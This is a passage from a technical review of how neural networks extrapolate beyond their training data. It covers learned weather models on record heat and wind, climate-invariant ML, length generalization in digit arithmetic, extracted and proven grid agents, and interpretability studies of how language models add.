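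The ranking also depends on the reference data. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models against ERA5, but measured HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead, using the same reference for all the models. On heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models beat HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES beat them when ECMWF's estimate was the reference. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence of a real weakness in the learned models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature, though it doesn't show that extrapolation is the cause.

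### Newer models that forecast probabilities

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), the researcher Leonardo Olivetti says that the learned models in Zhang's comparison belong to an older generation. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, and no longer have to predict the average. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same historical data.

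Results from 2026 contradict that expectation for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The learned models' advantage was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. They missed 50–52% of records in this way, while ECMWF missed 62–63%.

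Part of the learned models' advantage has little to do with extrapolation, because the ECMWF ensemble was too narrow. A simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, but the learned models still gave better probabilities. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits do not currently make the learned models' forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

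Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records, comparing four learned ensembles with ECMWF's on a score that covers both the probability and the size of an exceedance. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at a threshold two standard deviations above it (based on the year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum). Their advantage was larger at the higher threshold, which looks like the opposite of an extrapolation failure.

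But only 28 observed cases exceeded the higher threshold, and the ECMWF ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The learned ensembles scored better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts on those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than ECMWF. For wind, most of the learned ensembles either lost their advantage at high thresholds and long lead times or never had one.

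A model may be able to predict a local record without extrapolating. A temperature of 40°C is exceptional in London but common in Baghdad, and the same network learns from both places. It may be able to use heatwaves from another region, just as FourCastNet could use cyclones from another ocean. Testing this requires retraining the model without similar events from any region, and Wessel and colleagues recommend more such experiments.

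The newest models still make tropical cyclones too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but underestimated their peak winds. Its wind distribution was close to that of ERA5, which also understates cyclone winds, so the model may have learned this error from its data. Stronger winds went with lower pressure in its forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data), but this is a much weaker requirement than the balance equation that FourCastNet violated. FGN had trained on strong cyclones, so its success does not contradict Sun and colleagues' experiment.

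### A warmer climate

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likens unprecedented weather to a changed climate, both of which take a model outside its training data. But warming shifts the whole range of conditions, and there are no observations of the future climate to train on.

The grid cells of a climate model are often about 100 km wide, too coarse to show individual storm clouds. The model therefore needs a component that estimates how the clouds in a cell heat and moisten the air. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, trained networks to do this on detailed simulations of an ocean-covered planet. The training climate was 4°C colder than a reference similar to today's, and the test climate was 4°C warmer. The table gives the mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴:

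| Method | Training climate | Error in cold climate | Error in warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | cold | 288 | 759 |
| Network, raw inputs | cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | cold | 169 | 422 |
| Network, raw inputs | warm | 386 | 362 |

The network with raw inputs was more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate, but its error was almost three times as large in the warm one. It failed mainly in the tropics, where the air was warmer and moister than anything in its training data. A network trained in the warm climate generalized much better to the cold one, perhaps because the cooler regions of a warm planet resemble parts of a cold planet.

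Beucler and colleagues fixed most of the failure by rewriting three inputs as quantities whose range hardly changes with warming. The most important change was replacing raw humidity with relative humidity, which alone reduced the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten. The maximum amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by roughly 7% per degree, or about 70% over eight degrees, so raw humidity in the warm climate goes far beyond the training range. Relative humidity divides the amount of vapour by this maximum, so it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface by the dryness of the air near the surface.

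Rewriting the inputs brings the test data close to the training range, as the feature maps did in the controlled experiments. The raw inputs already included the temperature and humidity needed to calculate relative humidity. The network could in principle have learned the short formula for it, but training in the cold climate did not produce a version that worked in the warm one. Not every kind of physical knowledge helps. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier network that obeyed conservation laws to machine precision and still made large errors in a warmer climate.

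The network with rewritten inputs did worse than linear regression on the raw inputs when the cold-trained models were applied to a planet with continents instead of the ocean planet, at the same temperature. Its error was 297, compared with 242 for the regression. The rescaling of evaporation works less well over land, where evaporation also depends on the soil and plants. Beucler and colleagues also tested the component on its own, not inside a running climate model, where its errors could build up.

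They derived the candidate inputs from physics, but chose among them by testing how networks trained on the cold climate performed on the reference climate, which was 4°C warmer. They then confirmed the choice on the warmest climate. The selection therefore relied on simulations outside the training range, even though the final network never trained on them.

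## Arithmetic on digits: longer numbers and what networks compute inside

In most of the tests so far, networks received numbers as quantities, and extrapolation meant handling quantities outside the training range. Language models instead receive numbers as strings of digits. Larger numbers use the same ten digits in longer strings, so extrapolation becomes length generalization, which means answering correctly on strings longer than any in training.

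The law also takes a different form when numbers are written as digits. The schoolbook method of addition works through the columns from right to left. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. *Rational Transductors* (2026) explains that two digits create a carry if they add up to more than 9, stop an incoming carry if they add up to less than 9, and pass it along if they add up to exactly 9. With ten possible digits in each row and a carry of 0 or 1, there are only 200 cases, so a short program can handle them all and add numbers of any length.

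Small internal errors often don't affect the answer here, because the network only has to choose the right symbol. But one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so a network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, independently, gets only 37% of 1,000-digit sums right. Random test problems can also fail to reveal a faulty carry rule. Two random digits add up to exactly 9 one time in ten, so even in a 1,000-digit sum a carry rarely passes through more than three such columns in a row. A sum like 99,999 + 1 is a much harder test of the rule.

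### Why transformers fail on longer numbers

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, a mechanism called attention collects information from earlier positions. When the transformer adds two numbers, attention has to locate the digits in the same column. Many transformers mark each position with its own list of learned numbers, and training never adjusts the lists for positions past the end of the longest example.

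In *Rational Transductors*, a small transformer of this kind trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no 100-digit sums right. It had not been trained on the extra digit positions, which alone could explain the failure. A variant with no position marks and an added component that updates a running state at every digit learned the carry rule and applied it to much longer numbers, in tests of up to 1,000 digits.

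The order of the digits causes another difficulty. A transformer normally writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, but that digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the direction of the carries and the direction of writing. If the digits are in reverse order, each new digit of the answer depends only on its own column and one carry.

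Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, 200 in all, so a missing combination cannot explain any later failure. The model got 92% of the sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, its accuracy fell to 0.08%. Four other ways of handling positions did no better. Adding the longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 59%.

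Even then, the model got almost no genuine three-digit sums right. It used the hundreds digit of the answer as a signal that the tens column had produced a carry. This rule was always correct in training, because two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198. The training data therefore contained every step of addition but did not rule out this shortcut. Adding examples aimed at this confusion reversed the model's preference at the hundreds digit, while adding the same amount of ordinary data did not, but accuracy on three-digit sums was still below 5%. After further rounds of targeted examples, it reached 54% to 70%, depending on the carries involved.

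Before 2025, researchers had found several aids besides reversing the digits. Index hints are extra symbols in the text that label matching digits. Position coupling gives digits in the same column the same position mark. With a scratchpad, the model writes out intermediate steps, such as carries, before its answer.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reviews what these aids achieved. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on sums of up to 40 digits, and it got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Cho and colleagues used position coupling to reach 500-digit sums after training on up to 160 digits. Multiplication was harder. Another model by Cho and colleagues, trained on factors of up to 10 digits, had a median accuracy of at least 79% on products of up to 20 by 15 digits. The aids extended the range to between two and seven times the training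 length, and accuracy fell quickly beyond that. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers still struggle with longer binary addition without index hints.

### From the Neural GPU to agents on a grid

The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, extrapolated much further. It repeatedly applies one learned rule to a grid of cells, updating each cell based on its neighbours. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it only on questions and answers, with binary numbers of up to 20 digits, and it multiplied random 2,000-digit binary numbers without error. But Price and colleagues found in 2016 that only a few random initializations led to such results. Even the successful networks failed on long carries and on highly regular numbers, some of them only a few digits long.

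Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, gave the network more information. Their network controls an agent on an unbounded grid. At each step the agent reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. A hand-written expert program carries out schoolbook addition or multiplication in this way, and the training data record every symbol it reads, every symbol it writes and every move it makes. The data omit the program's internal state, such as whether it is carrying a 1, so the network has to learn what to store.

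The network stores a list of numbers h and has three tables of weights for each symbol x:

new h = A[x]·h

scores for the symbol to write = B[x]·h

scores for the move = C[x]·h

The agent then chooses the symbol and the move with the highest scores. The network has no activation function, and the 2026 paper's version for binary addition has only 891 weights.

The 2025 version learned binary addition from 20 recorded calculations with numbers of at most three digits, then added 3,850-digit numbers without error. The corresponding lengths were 2,450 digits for decimal addition, 600 for binary multiplication and 180 for decimal multiplication. In each case the researchers stopped because their GPU ran out of memory. In 2026, the best networks reached preset limits of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, in both binary and decimal. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of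 nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and every step was correct.

The tests included every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, because the Neural GPU had failed on such numbers. The table compares the two approaches on binary arithmetic, with lengths in binary digits:

| Task | Network | Training examples | Longest in training | Correct on random numbers | Also correct on repeated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
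| Addition | Neural GPU | about 200,000 | 20 | up to 2,000 | up to 20 at most |
| Addition | Agent (2026) | 25 | 3 | 5,000 or more | 5,000 or more |
| Multiplication | Neural GPU | about 200,000 | 20 | up to 2,000 | up to 8 at most |
| Multiplication | Agent (2026) | 100 | 5 | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |

The Neural GPU had to find a whole procedure from the answers alone, a harder problem than the agent's. The agent's training data included every step of the procedure, so it had to learn only how to use its memory. In most runs, Papazov and colleagues also set the length of h to the number of internal states in the expert program, and success depended on the learning-rate schedule. The special form of the network seems to matter less, since two standard recurrent designs trained on the same binary data reached the same limits.

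The training data were still consistent with more than one procedure. Papazov and colleagues constructed false controllers that match the expert on every input up to the training length but stop too early on longer ones. The false controllers for binary addition and multiplication need 14 and 38 internal states, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts. Networks with two or three times the expert's number of states could have represented them, but training produced a network that reached the limits in 10 of 12 configurations of this size. Gradient descent thus had a useful inductive bias here. Papazov and colleagues do not know where this bias comes from, and they compared the correct procedure with only one false controller per task.

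The same method also worked for a more general procedure that reads a description of a simple computer program from the grid and runs it. One controller was trained on 75 recorded runs of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then correctly ran those five programs and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols.

### Proving that a procedure is exact

No test of this kind can establish that a network is correct at every length. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two agents and compute a length such that, if the agents agree on all inputs up to that length, they must agree on all inputs. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. They therefore extracted a small machine from each trained network and proved the machine correct.

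To extract the machine, Papazov and colleagues ran the network on random inputs and recorded the values of h. They grouped values within a small distance ε of each other, treated each group as one state, and noted which state followed which after each symbol. If the same state and symbol led to different successors, they merged those successors, and if this produced a contradiction, they halved ε and started again. The result is a finite state diagram. The proof matches each state to a phase of the schoolbook method. It shows that the match holds at the start, and that every step preserves it and produces the right symbol and move. By induction, the machine is correct for numbers of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs for eight extracted machines, and Papazov and colleagues checked them, partly with programs that go through the finite list of cases.

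These proofs cover the extracted machines. They also cover the networks if h never drifts too far from the recorded states, which experiments support but nobody has proved. For one variant of the network, a sufficient condition is

μ > ε + 2ρ

Here μ is the smallest margin by which a correct action's score exceeds any other action's, ε is now the largest drift of h, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. The network then chooses the correct action at every step.

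Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove a result about training two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the same setting in which such networks continue in straight lines on real-valued inputs. They break binary addition into templates, each of which gives the correct response to one local pattern, such as two 1s in the same column. The network trains on single templates, then receives a whole calculation as a combination of templates and updates it repeatedly until the sum is complete. For 10-digit binary numbers, 40 training examples are enough to cover more than a million possible pairs.

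The proof depends on strong assumptions. The encoding must place the templates at right angles to one another, so that training on one doesn't disturb the response to another. After training, even an infinitely wide network's outputs vary with its random starting weights, so the method averages the outputs of a large ensemble of networks and rounds each result to 0 or 1 before the next step. The final result is then exact with high probability. Similar proofs cover multiplication and an instruction sufficient for any computation.

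This proof shows generalization to new combinations of digits, but not to longer numbers. The input size fixes the number of digits, and Papazov and colleagues point out that longer numbers require retraining. They add that their experiments with trained networks covered only rearrangements of bits, because an ensemble large enough for arithmetic would have required too much computation.

### Frontier models on long numbers

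Current language models do much better than the small transformers above. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave several of them 220 problems on 31 October 2026. These were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The models could reason before answering, with a budget of 32,768 tokens, but had to do the calculation themselves. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were exact at some of the longer lengths, and each model's total.

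| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The first three models made no errors on products or on sums of up to 100 digits. If digit errors were independent, Claude's 17 correct answers out of 20 at 1,000 digits would correspond to about one wrong digit in 6,000. But the wrong answers from GPT and Claude differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits, so some errors affected long stretches. The wrong answers looked just like correct ones. Most failures by Gemini and by the open-weight models came from running out of tokens. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the difference between 217 and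 216 is not meaningful.

A model that can run code can avoid these errors by passing the numbers to a program, which computes the exact result. This solves the problem for practical purposes, but, as Mohsenvand notes, the calculation then happens outside the network.

Mohsenvand also built a system in which a small model produces every digit itself. Ordinary software lays the problem out on a sheet and gives the model three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the software writes them down and moves on. Because nothing else passes from one step to the next, the model has only 2,446 possible inputs, even in multiplication, division and square roots. Mohsenvand proved that a model that is correct on all of them is correct on numbers of any length, provided that the software follows the schoolbook procedures correctly. The model was correct on all 2,446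 inputs and solved all 220 problems.

The 2,446 inputs were also its training data, so the network itself never had to generalise. The software breaks a long calculation into many repetitions of steps the network was trained on, which replaces extrapolation with interpolation. The guarantee also depends on restricting the network to these inputs. Mohsenvand constructed models that read their own earlier steps, as a language model does when it reasons in text. For any finite set of tests, one of these models passes them all but still makes a mistake in a longer calculation.

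### Many rules for ranges of numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, to see how they calculate. These models are much weaker than current ones. They answered short problems such as 226 − 68 without written reasoning. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't process these numbers digit by digit.

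To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues replaced internal values from one problem with values from another and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough for the calculation. Many of these units followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules, and a few more such rules can single out 158.

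An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such rule. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually had a smaller effect on other problems. The rules overlap, so the model could often answer correctly without one of them. When it made mistakes, it had relevant rules, but they gave too little support to the correct answer.

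Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorised answers. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published versions of the model from throughout its training. The heuristics were the main method from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and no general algorithm replaced them later. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,000, so every new range would need more rules of this kind. But the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, and they warn that models that read single digits may work differently.

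### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more structure in similar models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The internal values for a number a closely followed combinations of nine functions: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

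Each cosine and sine pair places the number a on a circle. Numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with T = 10, and all even numbers share a point on the circle with T = 2. Together, the circles and the straight line for a form a generalised helix.

The models can then add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. For 27 + 35, 27 is at 7 tenths of a turn on the circle with T = 10, and 35 is at 5 tenths. These add up to one full turn and 2 tenths, which gives a last digit of 2. On the circle with T = 100, the sum is at 62 hundredths of a turn.

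To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it with a wrong first number and then inserted the helix values for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, almost as much as inserting all the original internal values (8.34). Inserting values from a fit with powers of a, such as a² and a³, raised it by only 3.09. They also found that attention moves both helices to the end of the problem, some of the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't determine exactly how the model combines the two helices.

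A model could in principle use only the straight line, which would continue to larger numbers indefinitely. Preliminary tests suggested that GPT-J's line is too noisy for accurate addition. It also breaks sharply at 100, where GPT-J starts to represent numbers differently, so even this part of the representation depends on the range of numbers.

The two accounts overlap, because a unit that follows the circle with T = 10 can look like a rule about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that angle addition may be one method among several. Newer models may rely less on angle addition. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that the periodic directions they tested in Gemma4-12B-it had 23% of the effect of the full set of directions that controlled the answer,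 compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it had often computed the second digit of a two-digit answer before it wrote the first. When they replaced part of the stored answer with values for another number that had the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to that of the other number. All the answers were below 100, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model handles a long string of carries.

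### Modular addition

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, is the clearest case of gradient descent finding a general algorithm. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

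The trained network uses angle addition, with a few frequencies k. It turns a and b into sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, combines them with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each possible answer c roughly the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with different weights for the different frequencies. Every cosine reaches 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would also give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, but they are different answers for each frequency, so the correct one stands out in the total. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

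Although accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, the network's periodic structure developed gradually while that accuracy was still low. The jump came as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the delayed generalization did not occur.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found the same general method for modular addition in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows down the answer, though only approximately.

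If the network picks its frequencies at random, the number m that it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. It is enough that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With probability at least p, the correct answer's score then exceeds every other answer's score by more than δ times the correct answer's score. For a modulus of n = 113, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs only six. Most of the trained networks used similarly few frequencies. The exception was an MLP with one hidden layer and a separate on-off input for each number, which learned all the available frequencies (56 for n = 113).

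Gradient descent can also find a way to turn multiplication into addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. The network represented numbers by these exponents, called discrete logarithms, and added them as angles. The NALU has ordinary logarithms built into its design, whereas this network learned to use discrete ones during training.

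These networks did not have to extrapolate, however. There are only 113 numbers, and each occurs in many training pairs, so the test consists of new combinations of familiar numbers. The network treats each number as an arbitrary symbol and learns a separate list of values for it. If a number were missing from training, the training would not determine where the network places it on the circles.

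The cyclic structure also makes the law easy to express with sines and cosines. Numbers modulo 113 wrap around as angles do, so a few bounded functions can represent the law exactly over its whole domain. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a network has to distinguish numbers such as 62 and 162, which fall on the same point of a circle with T = 100. To do that, it needs a larger circle, an accurate straight line or more digits.

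Working digit by digit splits ordinary addition into a series of finite problems. In each column, the digit to write is the sum of two digits and a carry, modulo 10. A network can learn all 200 combinations of digits and carry from examples, but to add longer numbers it must also pass each carry to the right place and repeat the step for every column. Shintani's model had every combination in its training data but failed at this second part. The grid agents learned it from recorded moves, and in Mohsenvand's system ordinary software handles it.

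## Which kind of simplicity training prefers

Gradient descent found general procedures for modular addition and for the agents that add on a grid, but it missed the law in most of the tests on parabolas, sines and orbits. The failures suggest an argument about what training prefers:

1. Training prefers simple functions.
2. The law is the simplest function that fits the data.
3. Outside the training support, the trained network departs from the law.
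4. So the simplicity that training prefers is not shortness of program.

If a simple function were one with a short program, a learner that prefers simple functions would learn the law and apply it to every input. This also assumes that the network can compute the law and that the search is good enough to find it.

### Evidence for the preference

The most direct evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), which studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs have only 128 combinations, so each function can be written out in full as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The study measured a function's complexity by how well its string compresses under a Lempel–Ziv method, related to the one used in zip files.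 For example, the function that copies the first input has a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses much better than a typical string of 128 coin tosses.

Researchers set the weights of an untrained ten-layer tanh network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting computed. The probability of getting a particular function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. A function picked uniformly at random would almost never be simple.

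Mingard and colleagues then weakened this bias in some tanh networks by using larger random weights. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the test answers wrong on average. On simple targets, networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weak one. Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to outweigh the number of complex ones. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did similarly badly. Tests on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, showed the same pattern.

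Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in language models. They generated sequences of whole numbers from small formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i generates a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

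GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. These models generated sequences of ten binary symbols. A sequence's complexity was the length of its repeating block, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely.

In another experiment, they arranged tables of data, such as airline delays, as images with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on them. The networks generalised well, and a bound based on description length accounted for most of their performance:

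true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length in bits of a description of the trained network, n is the number of examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If a network compresses to 8,000 bits and is trained on 60,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its true error is at most 21.5 percentage points above its training error.

Both groups attribute most of the preference to the architecture rather than to gradient descent. In the Boolean experiment, the functions learned in training closely matched a prediction based only on random weights and the fit to the data.

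### A preference measured inside the support

These results do not show how a network behaves outside its training support. The bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. In the Boolean experiment, the test inputs are corners of the same seven-dimensional cube as the training inputs, and two networks count as the same function if they agree on all 128 corners, even if they return different values for an input of 2 or 10. Mingard and colleagues limit their study to discrete functions and classification. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the learning problems they discuss from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

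Between 1 and 2, x² has the same values as the rival function that follows the tangent line from 2 onwards, so any complexity measure based only on those values gives both the same score. A network's preference for simple tables of outputs, however strong, therefore cannot favor either continuation.

The measures are also only substitutes for program length. Lempel–Ziv compression detects repeated blocks, so it would rate the binary digits of π as complex, although a short program can print them. For the untrained GPT-2 models, simplicity meant repetition, but the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 follow a simple rule without ever repeating. The formulas in the GPT-3 test are closest to short laws, but each sequence was only 30 tokens long, and the test measured probabilities, not whether the model could continue a sequence indefinitely.

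Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer performs a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run many short programs that would generalise well, such as programs that loop for as long as a problem requires.

### What a parabola costs in straight pieces

A calculation shows how far a ReLU network's way of building functions can differ from a short program. Following Rocha and colleagues, take the part of the parabola x² between a and b, an interval of width h, and draw the straight line through its two end points. The line lies above the parabola by

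(x − a)(b − x)

This gap is zero at the ends and h²/4 in the middle. Lowering the line by half the largest gap leaves an error of h²/8 at both ends and in the middle, and no straight line has a smaller maximum error. For a curve with constant second derivative f″, the same steps give an error of f″h²/16, and for x², f″ = 2. A piece can therefore be at most √0.08, or about 0.283, wide to stay within 0.01 of x².

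| Range of x | Straight pieces needed | Layers needed in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 36 | 6 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 3,536 | 12 |
| 0 to 1,000,000 | 3,535,534 | 22 |

The program x × x has the same length in every row. Trained networks also need more pieces than the minimum. In 24 training runs, Rocha and colleagues measured errors 1.3 to 14.9 times the lowest possible for the number of pieces used. The number of pieces needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. To reduce the error by a factor of 100, a network needs about 10 times as many pieces for a curved function of one input, and about 10,000 times as many for a function of four.

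A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every bend, but depth makes pieces far cheaper, as the last column of the table shows. The construction behind it uses the "tent" function

T(t) = 2ReLU(t) − 4ReLU(t − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Each time the network applies T to its own output, the number of straight pieces doubles, so m layers produce 2^m pieces. For x between 0 and R, set t = x/R and compute

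R² · (t − T(t)/4 − T(T(t))/16 − …)

An approximation built from m tents equals x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points. With its output shifted down slightly, a network with twelve layers of three units each stays within 0.01 of x² for x up to 1,000. A single layer would need 3,535 units for the same accuracy.

The deep network still fails outside its range. The version for 0 to 1,000 continues in a straight line after 1,000 and returns about 2.5 million at x = 2,000, where x² is 4 million. Ten more layers would extend the range to a million, but every network of fixed size has a last bend, after which its output follows a straight line.

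The piece count therefore exaggerates the mismatch. The deep network's layers all follow one pattern, so describing the network takes little more than the pattern and the number of layers. A looser standard of accuracy also reduces the count. If the allowed error is 1% of x² instead of a fixed 0.01, each piece can end at 1.33 times the x value where it starts. Nine pieces then cover the range from 1 to 10, and 25 cover the range from 1 to 1,000. By any of these measures, a wider range still needs a larger approximation but not a longer program.

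But a learner has to describe only the data it receives. Suppose a description language has straight lines but no multiplication, each straight piece takes 20 bits, and defining multiplication takes 300. Approximating x² to within 0.01 between 0 and 3 takes 11 pieces, or 220 bits, which is shorter than defining multiplication. Between 0 and 10 it takes 36 pieces, or 720 bits, so multiplication is shorter. A learner that minimised description length in this language would find the parabola only from the wider range. Failure to extrapolate x² from a narrow range is therefore compatible with a preference for short descriptions, as long as the language can describe straight lines in few bits.

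### Starting from the exact solution

No ReLU network can represent x² exactly, so the parabola is a poor test of what training prefers. A better test uses a task the network can solve exactly and checks whether that solution has a lower training loss than the alternatives.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested LSTMs on strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network that reads such a string one letter at a time needs only a counter to predict when the string ends. They built by hand an LSTM with three hidden units that counts correctly, and it was right on every string with up to 1,500 a's. The best LSTM they trained by gradient descent first failed at 73 a's. The training strings contained at most 21 a's, and the validation strings contained between 22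 and 71.

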